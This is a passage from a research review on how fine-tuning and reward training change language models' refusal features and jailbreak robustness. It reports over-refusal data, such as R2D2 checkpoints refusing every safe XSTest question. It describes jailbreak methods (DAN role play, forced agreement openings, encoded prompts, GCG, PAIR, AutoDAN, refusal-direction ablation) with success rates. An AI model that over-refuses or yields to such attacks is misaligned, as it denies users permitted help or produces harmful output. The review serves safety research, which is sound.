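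This can be true even though Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat model's refusal direction. They concluded that safety tuning repurposes an existing direction. For example, suppose a base model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by (5, 1), where the first number reflects vocabulary. Tuning later connects the second to refusal, so the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1). The cosine between (5, 1) and (0, 1) is only about 0.2, yet harmful prompts score higher along (0, 1) in both models.

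On this reading, tuning changes what a feature controls, which fits the view that features can survive while their effect on the output changes. But comparisons with finished chat models cannot isolate the effect of reward training.

### Tracking features with one autoencoder

Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at the start of training doesn't correspond to feature 500 at the end. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track.

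They save the model at regular intervals during reinforcement learning, run every saved version on prompts, and pool the activations. They then train a single autoencoder on the whole pool and freeze it. In their main experiment, it has 12,288 features and keeps only the 32 most active ones for each input. Finally, they encode each checkpoint's activations with the frozen autoencoder and calculate the drift of each feature $f$:

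$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Here $\bar a_f(t)$ is the feature's average activation at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the final checkpoint. A feature refers to the same direction at every checkpoint, so a positive drift means that training made the model activate that direction more strongly. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so differences between checkpoints cannot come from differences in the answers.

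The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on math problems. The model received a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, next to the output.

This pattern does not mean that training altered only the late layers' weights, because the residual stream carries early changes forward. The absolute sizes are also hard to interpret, because elsewhere in the paper the drift of one layer-27 feature ranges from 0.16 to 0.81, depending on the training run.

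The features that grew mostly fired on formatting: arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that shrank fired more on the problem's content, such as units and the things being counted, and on connecting text. To test whether the growing features caused the improvement, the researchers added their directions to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning.

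| Share of answers | Original model | Original model with steering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5% | 19% | 18% |
| Correct in any format | 28% | 33% | 31% |
| In the wrapper, correct or not | 9% | 60% | 53% |

The original model often reached the right answer but left out the wrapper, and steering mostly fixed that. Du, Tang and colleagues report that steering recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they do not show how they calculated this. In the table, steering did at least as well as training on every measure, with overlapping confidence intervals. The table shows the best of four steering strengths, and at twice that strength accuracy fell to almost zero.

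After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training changed more than the format. The trained model's arithmetic also depended on a particular set of features. Removing them cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 24%, but forcing them on in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Refusal could work the same way, so if adding a direction failed to restore refusals, this would not prove that the model had lost the feature.

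The overall shift was not negligible, though Du, Tang and colleagues describe it as small. They divided the number of features active both before and after training by the number active at either time, and this ratio fell from 1 to 0.716. If the same number of features were active before and after training, about 83% of the original features were still active. The autoencoder leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could miss a lot of change.

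These results count against the idea that reward training always overhauls a model's features. They fit the objectives view well, because the features that grew were closely tied to what the reward required. They also show that a model can change its behaviour by using its existing features more. But the model was small and trained on a mathematics reward, and the researchers did not track any safety features. An autoencoder trained on mathematics prompts may not even contain a refusal feature. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, formatting features again grew the most, although the causal tests there were inconclusive.

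Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, also found that a mathematics reward largely preserved existing features. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating full worked solutions. To compare each copy with the base model, they used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared set of features. For each feature, it learns a separate vector for rebuilding each model's activations, and the relative size of these vectors shows which model the feature belongs to:

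$$\mathrm{NRN} = \frac{\|W_{\mathrm{tuned}}\|_1}{\|W_{\mathrm{base}}\|_1 + \|W_{\mathrm{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the tuned model has it. Imitation produced many features above 0.8 and some near 0, which belonged almost entirely to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The pattern held for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

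The most distinctive features of the reward-trained model differed from one checkpoint to the next, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of continuing change. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that features from separate crosscoders need not correspond. Fixed-SAE Track was designed to avoid this problem.

Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in the smaller Qwen model that seemed to carry its improvement over to other subjects. Removing them from the reward-trained model made many of its answers wrong, and amplifying them in the base model made many of its answers right. But they ran these tests on questions the base model had got wrong and the trained model had got right, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. The tests are therefore weaker evidence that reward training works through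 existing features than the crosscoder comparison is.

### Refusal across the stages of OLMo

The released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B come closest to showing how reward training affects refusal itself, although they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found that the refusal direction hardly turned after supervised fine-tuning, but the effect of removing it changed. With the direction intact, every tuned checkpoint refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Removing it eliminated far fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than after DPO or RLVR.

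Judged by cosine similarity alone, the refusal direction had settled by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The intervention suggests that later models relied more heavily on that same direction. This favours the view that training can change a feature's influence without changing the feature, although here the influence grew. But the reward may not be responsible, because other things also changed between stages.

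The same study offers an explanation for why one direction controls so much. Safety datasets contain many refusals that start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". When a model learns to begin a refusal with token $r$, the gradient at its last-layer activation is

$$g = Wp - w_r$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for that token, $p$ holds the model's current probabilities for all tokens, and $Wp$ is the average output vector under those probabilities. If every refusal starts with the same token, every gradient contains the same $-w_r$. Training then pushes the activations for very different harmful prompts in much the same direction.

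The stable rank of the target tokens is one divided by the frequency of the most common opening. It is about 1.3 if 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four openings. The study tested whether this variety also appears in the model's refusal features. It paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, fine-tuned OLMo separately on each set, and compared the models once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, refusal was spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

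RLHF could make refusal more brittle in this way if it narrowed a model's refusals to a few stock phrases. The feature would remain, but a single disturbance could more easily switch it off. This is speculation, because the derivation covers only supervised training. The attack also requires direct access to the activations, so it is unclear whether varied openings would help against jailbreak prompts.

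### How the training objective shapes refusal circuits

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined which parts of a network produce refusals after different kinds of training. They trained each of three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate safe answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third method, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), trained the models to imitate preferred answers while making them more likely relative to rejected ones, without a reference model.

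Both forms of fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts from the same safety collection, and its results may partly reflect this difference in data. The researchers left out online reinforcement learning because they could not make a matched comparison with models that generate their own training answers. Their study can therefore show that the training objective affects how a model computes refusal, but it does not test RLHF.

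To locate the computation, they used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activation of one layer or component with its activation on a paired harmless prompt, and measured the effect on the model's preference for refusing. If $L$ is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token, the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\mathrm{patched}} - L_{\mathrm{harmful}}}{L_{\mathrm{harmless}} - L_{\mathrm{harmful}}}$$

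If $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, so the component accounts for half of the difference between the prompts. A negative effect means the component made refusal less likely.

The table shows where the effects were strongest, along with attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts (WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT) and over-refusal on XSTest.

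| Model and training | Strongest effects on refusal | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | One attention head, against refusal | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Llama, reasoning | One late MLP, for refusal | 45% | 7% | 43% |
| Llama, ORPO | Spread over MLPs | 22% | 1% | 34% |
| Gemma, supervised | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | 44% | 31% | 36% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Late MLPs, some for and some against | 39% | 8% | 1% |
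| Gemma, ORPO | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | 3% | 0% | 32% |
| Qwen, supervised | Late MLPs, for refusal | 35% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen, reasoning | One late MLP, against refusal | 37% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Late MLPs, for refusal | 19% | 4% | 32% |

Both the training objective and the base model mattered. Supervised fine-tuning gave a prominent role to one attention head in Llama, to many components in Gemma and to MLPs in Qwen. The refusal directions also differed between objectives, and in all three models the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training.

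This last difference may partly reflect timing. A model trained to reason first does not need to determine by the end of the prompt whether it will refuse, so its activations there may represent the upcoming reasoning more than the refusal. The base models also had no dedicated safety training, so the study shows how refusal forms rather than whether later training damages it. It still supports the objectives view on one point, because the form of the training objective affected the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour.

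Nguyen and colleagues also compared types of attack, with 60 prompts for each. After supervised fine-tuning, role play succeeded 65% of the time against Llama, and telling the model to start with a cheerful agreement succeeded 57% of the time. Attacks of this kind succeeded roughly 50–60% of the time against Gemma. Reasoning-augmented training cut these success rates to about 20% or less in both models, and ORPO blocked nearly all of the attacks. Qwen resisted such framing better but was more vulnerable to encoded requests. After ORPO, 18% of harmful prompts with their vowels removed still succeeded.

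The researchers attribute these patterns to the refusal circuits. They argue that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so models that rely on heads for refusal are easier to fool by reframing a request. Their results for Gemma make this doubtful. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over Gemma's components, yet framing attacks often worked after supervised fine-tuning and never worked after ORPO. Encoded requests already succeeded more than 70% of the time against the base version of Qwen, so Qwen's weakness to them may come from pre-training rather than from the refusal circuit.

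Patching results also poorly predicted where an intervention would work best. In Gemma with reasoning-augmented training, adding the refusal direction at the layers where patching had the largest effect lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 33%. Adding it at earlier layers, where the direction was strong, lowered the rate from 36% to 17%. A study that tracked only the layers with the largest patching effects could therefore miss changes in the layers where refusal is easiest to influence.

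## Whether reward optimisation does more harm than other fine-tuning

A sceptic could accept that models become easier to jailbreak after RLHF but argue that this happens only because RLHF is additional training, not because it optimises a reward. Any later training can overwrite part of what safety training taught. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, without any reward, was enough to make safe models answer harmful requests.

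The obvious test is to take two copies of a safe model, train one with a reward and the other without one, and attack both. Both should get the same amount of training, but that could mean the same number of tokens, the same improvement on the task or the same distance from the starting model. The result may depend on which of these the researchers hold fixed.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

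Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, held the number of tokens fixed. They fine-tuned chat models on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, cybersecurity answers and legal reasoning. Every run used LoRA with the same settings and stopped after a set number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO with three less familiar objectives:

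- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label for safe or unsafe behaviour in front of each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting rewrites half of the training prompts to ask openly for bad behaviour, so that the model associates such behaviour with explicit requests for it.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The researchers then put harmful requests into five fixed jailbreak templates. One told the model to start by saying it was happy to help, and another told it to play DAN ("do anything now"), a character with no restrictions. The others asked for role play, a Wikipedia article, or a translation into Zulu followed by an answer.

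Up to 50,000 training tokens, the attack success rate was similar for all six objectives. With more training, it rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and ORPO ended with the lowest rate. Across five models, the results grouped mainly by model at 25,000 tokens and began to group by objective at 400,000.

This suggests that the amount of training is not the only thing that matters. It does not show that preference training is especially harmful, since supervised fine-tuning did about as badly as DPO. The comparison was also uneven, because the rejected answers in the DPO and ORPO pairs included unsafe ones, which gave these two objectives safety information that supervised fine-tuning lacked. This makes ORPO's good result less surprising and DPO's poor result more surprising. The model trained with ORPO also learned less mathematics. At 800,000 tokens, it reached 60.0% accuracy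 with an attack success rate of 8.7%, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

The differences between objectives mostly disappear in the averages over all training budgets. For Llama 3.1 8B on engineering, law and cybersecurity, every objective had an average attack success rate between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals within each subject overlap. On mathematics, ORPO averaged 6.8%, supervised fine-tuning 8.5%, DPO 9.1% and KL-regularised training 11.5%. KL-regularised training had the highest average of the six objectives, and its interval lies just above the one for supervised fine-tuning, although according to the paper's summary KL regularisation substantially reduces vulnerability. The averages include small budgets, so an advantage at large budgets could be missed.

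It is unclear why the KL penalty did so badly here. Its coefficient was only 0.001, but too weak a penalty should give roughly the same result as supervised fine-tuning, not a worse one. The printed formula subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift, though this may be a misprint. The penalty did seem to limit changes in other behaviour. On questions about narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits, the KL-regularised and ORPO models showed almost no change, while supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting increased agreement at the largest budgets.

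None of the six objectives is online reinforcement learning, so the study can show that the form of the loss may matter, but not what effect training on a reward has.

### Verifiable rewards compared with imitation

Cho and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for mathematics and code. They compared six RLVR models and two reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning, each with the model it started from. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails.

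The table gives the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the 1,418 test prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
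| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average fall comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to most of these requests before further training, so it had little safety to lose. In the other four RLVR runs, the rate across all five prompt sets rose by about 2 points on average. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model and came almost entirely from BeaverTails. On the other four sets, that model's rate changed by no more than 2.5 points.

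RLVR still looks much less harmful than supervised fine-tuning. From the same 32-billion-parameter starting point, RLVR raised the BeaverTails score by about 6 points, while the two supervised models scored 18 and 40 points higher. But other developers trained the supervised models on their own data, so the models differ in the content and amount of training as well as the method. The small rises after RLVR are roughly what the covariance formula predicts when reward and safety are almost unrelated.

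The test prompts were mostly direct requests for harmful help, with "Let's think step by step" added at the end, so the results show little about resistance to jailbreaks.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

The same gap between reinforcement learning and imitation appears outside safety, in research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score on other tests. Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on general-knowledge questions when trained to imitate a larger model's correct answers, but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tests. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on average. The other tasks and models showed the same pattern, with GRPO's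 losses usually close to zero.

Two of the other tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety, so these results are more relevant than most work on forgetting. However, the published losses average safety together with mathematics and general knowledge. The largest loss for GRPO among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models was 3.4 points, after training Llama to follow instructions. Because this is an average over five tests, it could reflect a small loss on every test or a 17-point loss on one safety test and none on the rest.

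Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in three ways: it trains on answers the current model generates (on-policy data), it usually has a KL penalty, and it weights each answer by how much better it is than expected. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's weighting, also caused little forgetting in most cases. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting if the starting model had generated them all in advance, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data accounts for most of the difference.

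Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on distance. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the old one $\pi_0$ on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A small example shows why on-policy training keeps this divergence low. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in three wordings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. A reward for correctness treats all three wordings alike, so training can cut the wrong answer's probability to 0.01 and keep the wordings in their original proportions, which gives a divergence of about 0.43. If the model is instead trained to imitate demonstrations that always use the third wording, that wording's probability might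 rise to 0.97 and the other three probabilities fall to 0.01 each. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the second has a divergence of about 2.93.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model's divergence from its original version predicts how much it forgets. They used a small network that labels handwritten digits, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit. A curve based on divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both imitation and reinforcement learning. When they built the demonstrations to have the lowest possible divergence, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models the curve explained 71% of the variation, but none of those tests measured refusal or jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own models, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases the model that had diverged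 further forgot less.

Two newer papers support parts of this account. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier and finds that even entirely correct demonstrations cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the classifier because its reward does not favour one correct answer over another. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces forgetting during imitation by mixing in the model's own outputs. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut forgetting by 42–46% compared with replaying the original training data.

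Given these findings, the sceptic can argue that damage may depend on how far training moves the model, whatever the method. This is a better argument than "more training does more damage". RLHF with PPO also trains on the model's own answers, so one might expect it to do less damage than imitation for the same improvement.

However, these experiments rewarded correct answers, whereas a learned reward model scores style as well as content. Two equally correct answers can therefore get very different rewards, which can push the model a long way towards the preferred style. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from where the model started. A model can also lose robustness without forgetting anything, because a reward that favours compliance can make it stop refusing.

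### PPO and DPO with human preferences

Of the controlled comparisons, the one by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) in *More RLHF, More Trust?* is closest to ordinary RLHF. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the preferred answers from Bai and colleagues' comparison data, then ran PPO and DPO separately from each fine-tuned model. PPO used a public reward model that ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

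The table gives the change from the original model to the end of training, averaged over the four models and both methods.

| Measure | Relative change | Where most of it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
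| Failure to recognise immoral actions | Down 31% | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO and DPO |
| Toxic text | Little change | Slight rise, then a fall after PPO and DPO |

On two of the three measures that got worse, imitation training caused most of the decline before preference training began, which fits the sceptical position. The exception is privacy, where the test has the user tell the model something confidential, stress that it must stay private, and then ask for it. The researchers suggest that helpfulness comparisons make a model more inclined to do whatever the user asked most recently, a weakness similar to the one jailbreaks exploit.

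The results on stereotypes and morality may both have arisen simply because the model became more likely to say yes. The researchers measured bias by asking the model whether it agreed with a prejudiced statement, and moral judgement by describing an immoral action and asking whether it was against human morality. Saying yes more often would therefore make the model look both more prejudiced and more ethical. The researchers' own explanation for the rise in bias, that models learn from preference data to agree with users, is consistent with this.

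Some of the toxicity and bias tests included hostile system prompts, but none of the tests was a jailbreak. The models also started with no safety training, so they had no robustness for RLHF to damage.

### Jailbreak resistance before and after preference training

No published study appears to have applied RLHF to a model after robustness training, such as R2D2 or latent adversarial training, and measured the attack success rate before and after RLHF. The closest substitute is developers' testing of a model after each stage of an ordinary training pipeline.

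*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a newer generation of OLMo, gives safety results after each stage of fine-tuning for models that answer directly (Instruct) and models that reason first (Think). Each cell in the table shows the rate after supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A higher number means a safer model in the first three rows and less over-refusal in the last row.

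| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to plain harmful requests (*HarmBench*) | 88 → 94 → 95% | 91 → 94 → 96% | 68 → 73 → 75% | 67 → 70 → 74% |
| DAN jailbreaks refused | 90 → 83 → 75% | 94 → 85 → 85% | 19 → 20 → 23% | 17 → 16 → 20% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 81 → 73 → 69% | 84 → 52 → 61% | 23 → 28 → 39% | 18 → 18 → 26% |
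| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 88 → 96 → 98% | 87 → 100 → 99% | 99 → 99 → 99% | 99 → 100 → 100% |

The Instruct models became easier to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning, mostly during DPO. Over the same stages, they became safer on plain harmful requests. A study that used only plain requests would have missed the loss of robustness, and Cho and colleagues used mostly plain requests.

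The same models also stopped refusing so many harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so they may simply have become more willing to answer anything in that style. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate willingness from the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, the usual measure of that ability is

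$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the smaller Instruct model, $H$ fell from 0.809 to 0.691 between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, and $F$ fell from 0.119 to 0.020. This gives a $d'$ of about 2.05 at the start and 2.55 at the end. The larger model also ended with a higher value than it started with. By this measure, the models became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart while refusing fewer of both.

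This is hard to reconcile with serious damage to the features that detect harm, but it is consistent with a stronger push towards answering, the $c$ in the earlier toy example. However, the calculation assumes that an internal refusal score follows normal distributions with equal spread, and it takes the harmless rate from only 250 prompts. It also treats all jailbreaks as one group, so it could miss a loss of resistance to a particular kind.

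Reinforcement learning, by contrast, made the Think models harder to jailbreak, though from a very low starting point. Olmo 3.1, a later version of the larger Think model, refused 72% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 26% for its predecessor, and still answered 92% of the harmless ones. The effect of reinforcement learning on robustness therefore varies even within one family of models.

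In Olmo 3, as in the earlier OLMo checkpoints, both the data and the method change between stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the training data, which includes safety examples in both the supervised and DPO stages. The recipe also differs from standard RLHF in that GPT-4.1 judged many of the preference pairs and the last stage was RLVR.

An outside audit of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints also found mixed results. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. DPO raised this share in both the Instruct and Think models, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. By the end of training, the Instruct model's rate on AILuminate was 9.8%, up from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning. In the developers'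 *HarmBench* results, however, DPO made the models safer, so the measured effect depends on the choice of requests and judge.

The audit also covered models that went from pre-training to reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 10.3% after training with rewards for following instructions, 25.7% with rewards for code, 35.1% for mathematics, and 55.7% for a general set of tasks. The training prompts differed as well as the rewards, but a 45-point range among models from the same base is hard to explain if all further training does the same damage.

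The effect of preference tuning on safety can also depend on which models wrote the preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that preference tuning slightly lowered average safety compared with the supervised model it started from, on a group of tests that included two sets of jailbreaks. The paper's own method, which trains on pairs of answers from two weak models and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred, lowered safety less than the standard preference data did. But one model trained this way was easier to jailbreak than the standard version, even though it refused more plain harmful requests. The suggested reason is that the model that wrote the preferred answers was easier to jailbreak than the one that wrote the rejected answers, so the pairs trained the new model towards weaker resistance.

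*Follow the Gradient* (2026) used the same method to train four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a standard dataset and on a version filtered to remove examples that degrade safety. Filtering lowered the attack success rate in all four models at similar levels of capability. Removing random examples did not help in the Qwen model: GCG attacks succeeded 52% of the time after random removal, compared with 48% after training on the full dataset. So even without a reward, the damage depends on the content of the examples, and the amount of training cannot fully explain it.

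## Whether one model can be trained to be both robust and helpful

A training run makes a model both robust and helpful only if attack success falls while over-refusal and scores on ordinary tasks stay about the same. Some methods seem to make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but most of these also make it refuse more borderline requests. Over-refusal is also the measurement that studies most often leave out or handle badly.

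### R2D2 over 500 training steps

Lan and colleagues show the trade-off clearly because they followed one model through training. They trained one copy of the base Mistral-7B model with R2D2 and a second copy with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, each for 500 steps. At each checkpoint, they replayed a stored set of GCG attacks and asked the 250 safe questions in XSTest.

| Checkpoint | R2D2: attacks succeeded | R2D2: safe questions refused | Supervised: attacks succeeded | Supervised: safe questions refused |
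|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stable refusals | 0% | 100% | 64% | 28% |
| Step 50 | 0% | 100% | 51% | 6% |
| Step 100 | 0% | 100% | 57% | 8% |
| Step 250 | 4% | 66% | 59% | 8% |
| Step 500 | 25% | 23% | 58% | 8% |

Three annotators also rated replies to 60 harmless requests, without knowing which checkpoint had produced each reply. At step 50, none of the replies were even partly helpful. At step 500, 25% were clearly helpful and 87% were at least partly helpful.

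The later checkpoints looked worse under new attacks. When the researchers generated fresh GCG prompts against each checkpoint, the success rate was 0% at step 50, 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 0%, 16% and 27% of the time. At step 250, the model was more likely to refuse a safe question (66.4%) than to withstand a new GCG attack (58.5%). The supervised model was tested only on stored attacks, so it is unclear how much of R2D2's advantage would remain if both models faced new ones.

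The measure $d'$, used earlier for Olmo 3, helps separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. If every failed stored attack counts as a refusal, $d'$ is about 1.4 at both step 250 and step 500. The model became far more willing to answer between those steps, but not much better or worse at telling the prompts apart. For the supervised model at step 500, $d'$ is about 1.2. The comparison is rough because GCG prompts contain strange strings of tokens that the safe questions lack.

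The run involved no reward model and no human preferences. Robustness and usefulness can therefore conflict without RLHF.

### A weaker direction in an earlier layer

To see what changed inside the model, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controlled refusal, excluding any whose removal changed the output on safe prompts too much. This direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but in layer 0, the first layer, at steps 250 and 500.

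The direction in layer 0 at step 250 controlled refusal much less well than the best direction at step 100, so refusal probably did not simply move from one end of the network to the other. The best direction's total score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 between those steps, and the part that measures control over refusing fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. Directions in late layers could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones, but could become harder to use within the limit on side effects. Refusal may therefore have become more entangled with ordinary answering, leaving only a weak direction in an early layer that the researchers could remove without large side effects.

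Removing the layer-0 direction made the model refuse more, whereas ablation stopped models from refusing in the experiments by Arditi and colleagues. Ablating the top three directions at step 500 cut attack success from 25% to 0%, but it also raised refusals of safe questions from 23% to 97% and reduced clearly helpful answers from 25% to 3%. A layer-0 direction may mostly carry information about vocabulary, and without it the model may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and so refuse by default. At step 50, ablating the late-layer directions stopped the refusals, but every answer was then empty or nonsensical.

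R2D2's robustness did not come from spreading refusal over more directions, since the effective rank stayed near 1.24. It did not come from greater drift either, since by step 500 the largest angle between the old and new subspaces was 43 degrees after R2D2, compared with 53 degrees after supervised fine-tuning.

### Teaching a model to refuse without its refusal feature

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) gives a more favourable result. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) first examined how jailbreaks work by comparing three chat models' activations on harmful requests before and after four kinds of attack. The attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal feature, much more so than chance would predict. When the researchers reset that feature to its average value on unmodified harmful requests, the attacks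 almost stopped working.

This is useful evidence for the second link in the claim, that resistance to adversarial prompts depends on particular features, because most ablation experiments use plain requests. But adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the reset may have blocked attacks partly by forcing refusals. Yu and colleagues did report that the reset didn't reduce the quality of the models' output.

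ReFAT removes the refusal feature during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}} = -\,p\,\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x,\ H(x) - R\big) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x,\ H(x)\big)$$

where $H(x)$ stands for the activations at all layers, $H(x) - R$ for the same activations without the refusal feature, and $p$ for the probability of removing it. A second loss trains the model to answer harmless requests normally. The refusal feature changes as the model learns, so the researchers recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This is cheap: ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes per update, against 2,566 for R2D2.

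The table compares the methods on GCG, PAIR (in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works), and direct ablation of the refusal feature. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates answers out of 10.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | Safe XSTest questions not answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27% | 30% | 53% | 3% | 65.9 | 7.24 |
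| with R2D2 | 23% | 19% | 44% | 10% | 64.4 | 6.66 |
| with latent adversarial training | 9% | 21% | 45% | 2% | 63.8 | 6.54 |
| with ReFAT | 13% | 12% | 10% | 2% | 65.2 | 6.98 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 64% | 70% | 86% | 8% | 58.9 | 7.02 |
| with R2D2 | 23% | 40% | 45% | 20% | 57.2 | 6.97 |
| with ReFAT | 17% | 22% | 21% | 12% | 58.2 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61% | 38% | 93% | 11% | 52.0 | 6.60 |
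| with ReFAT | 12% | 9% | 19% | 11% | 52.4 | 6.53 |

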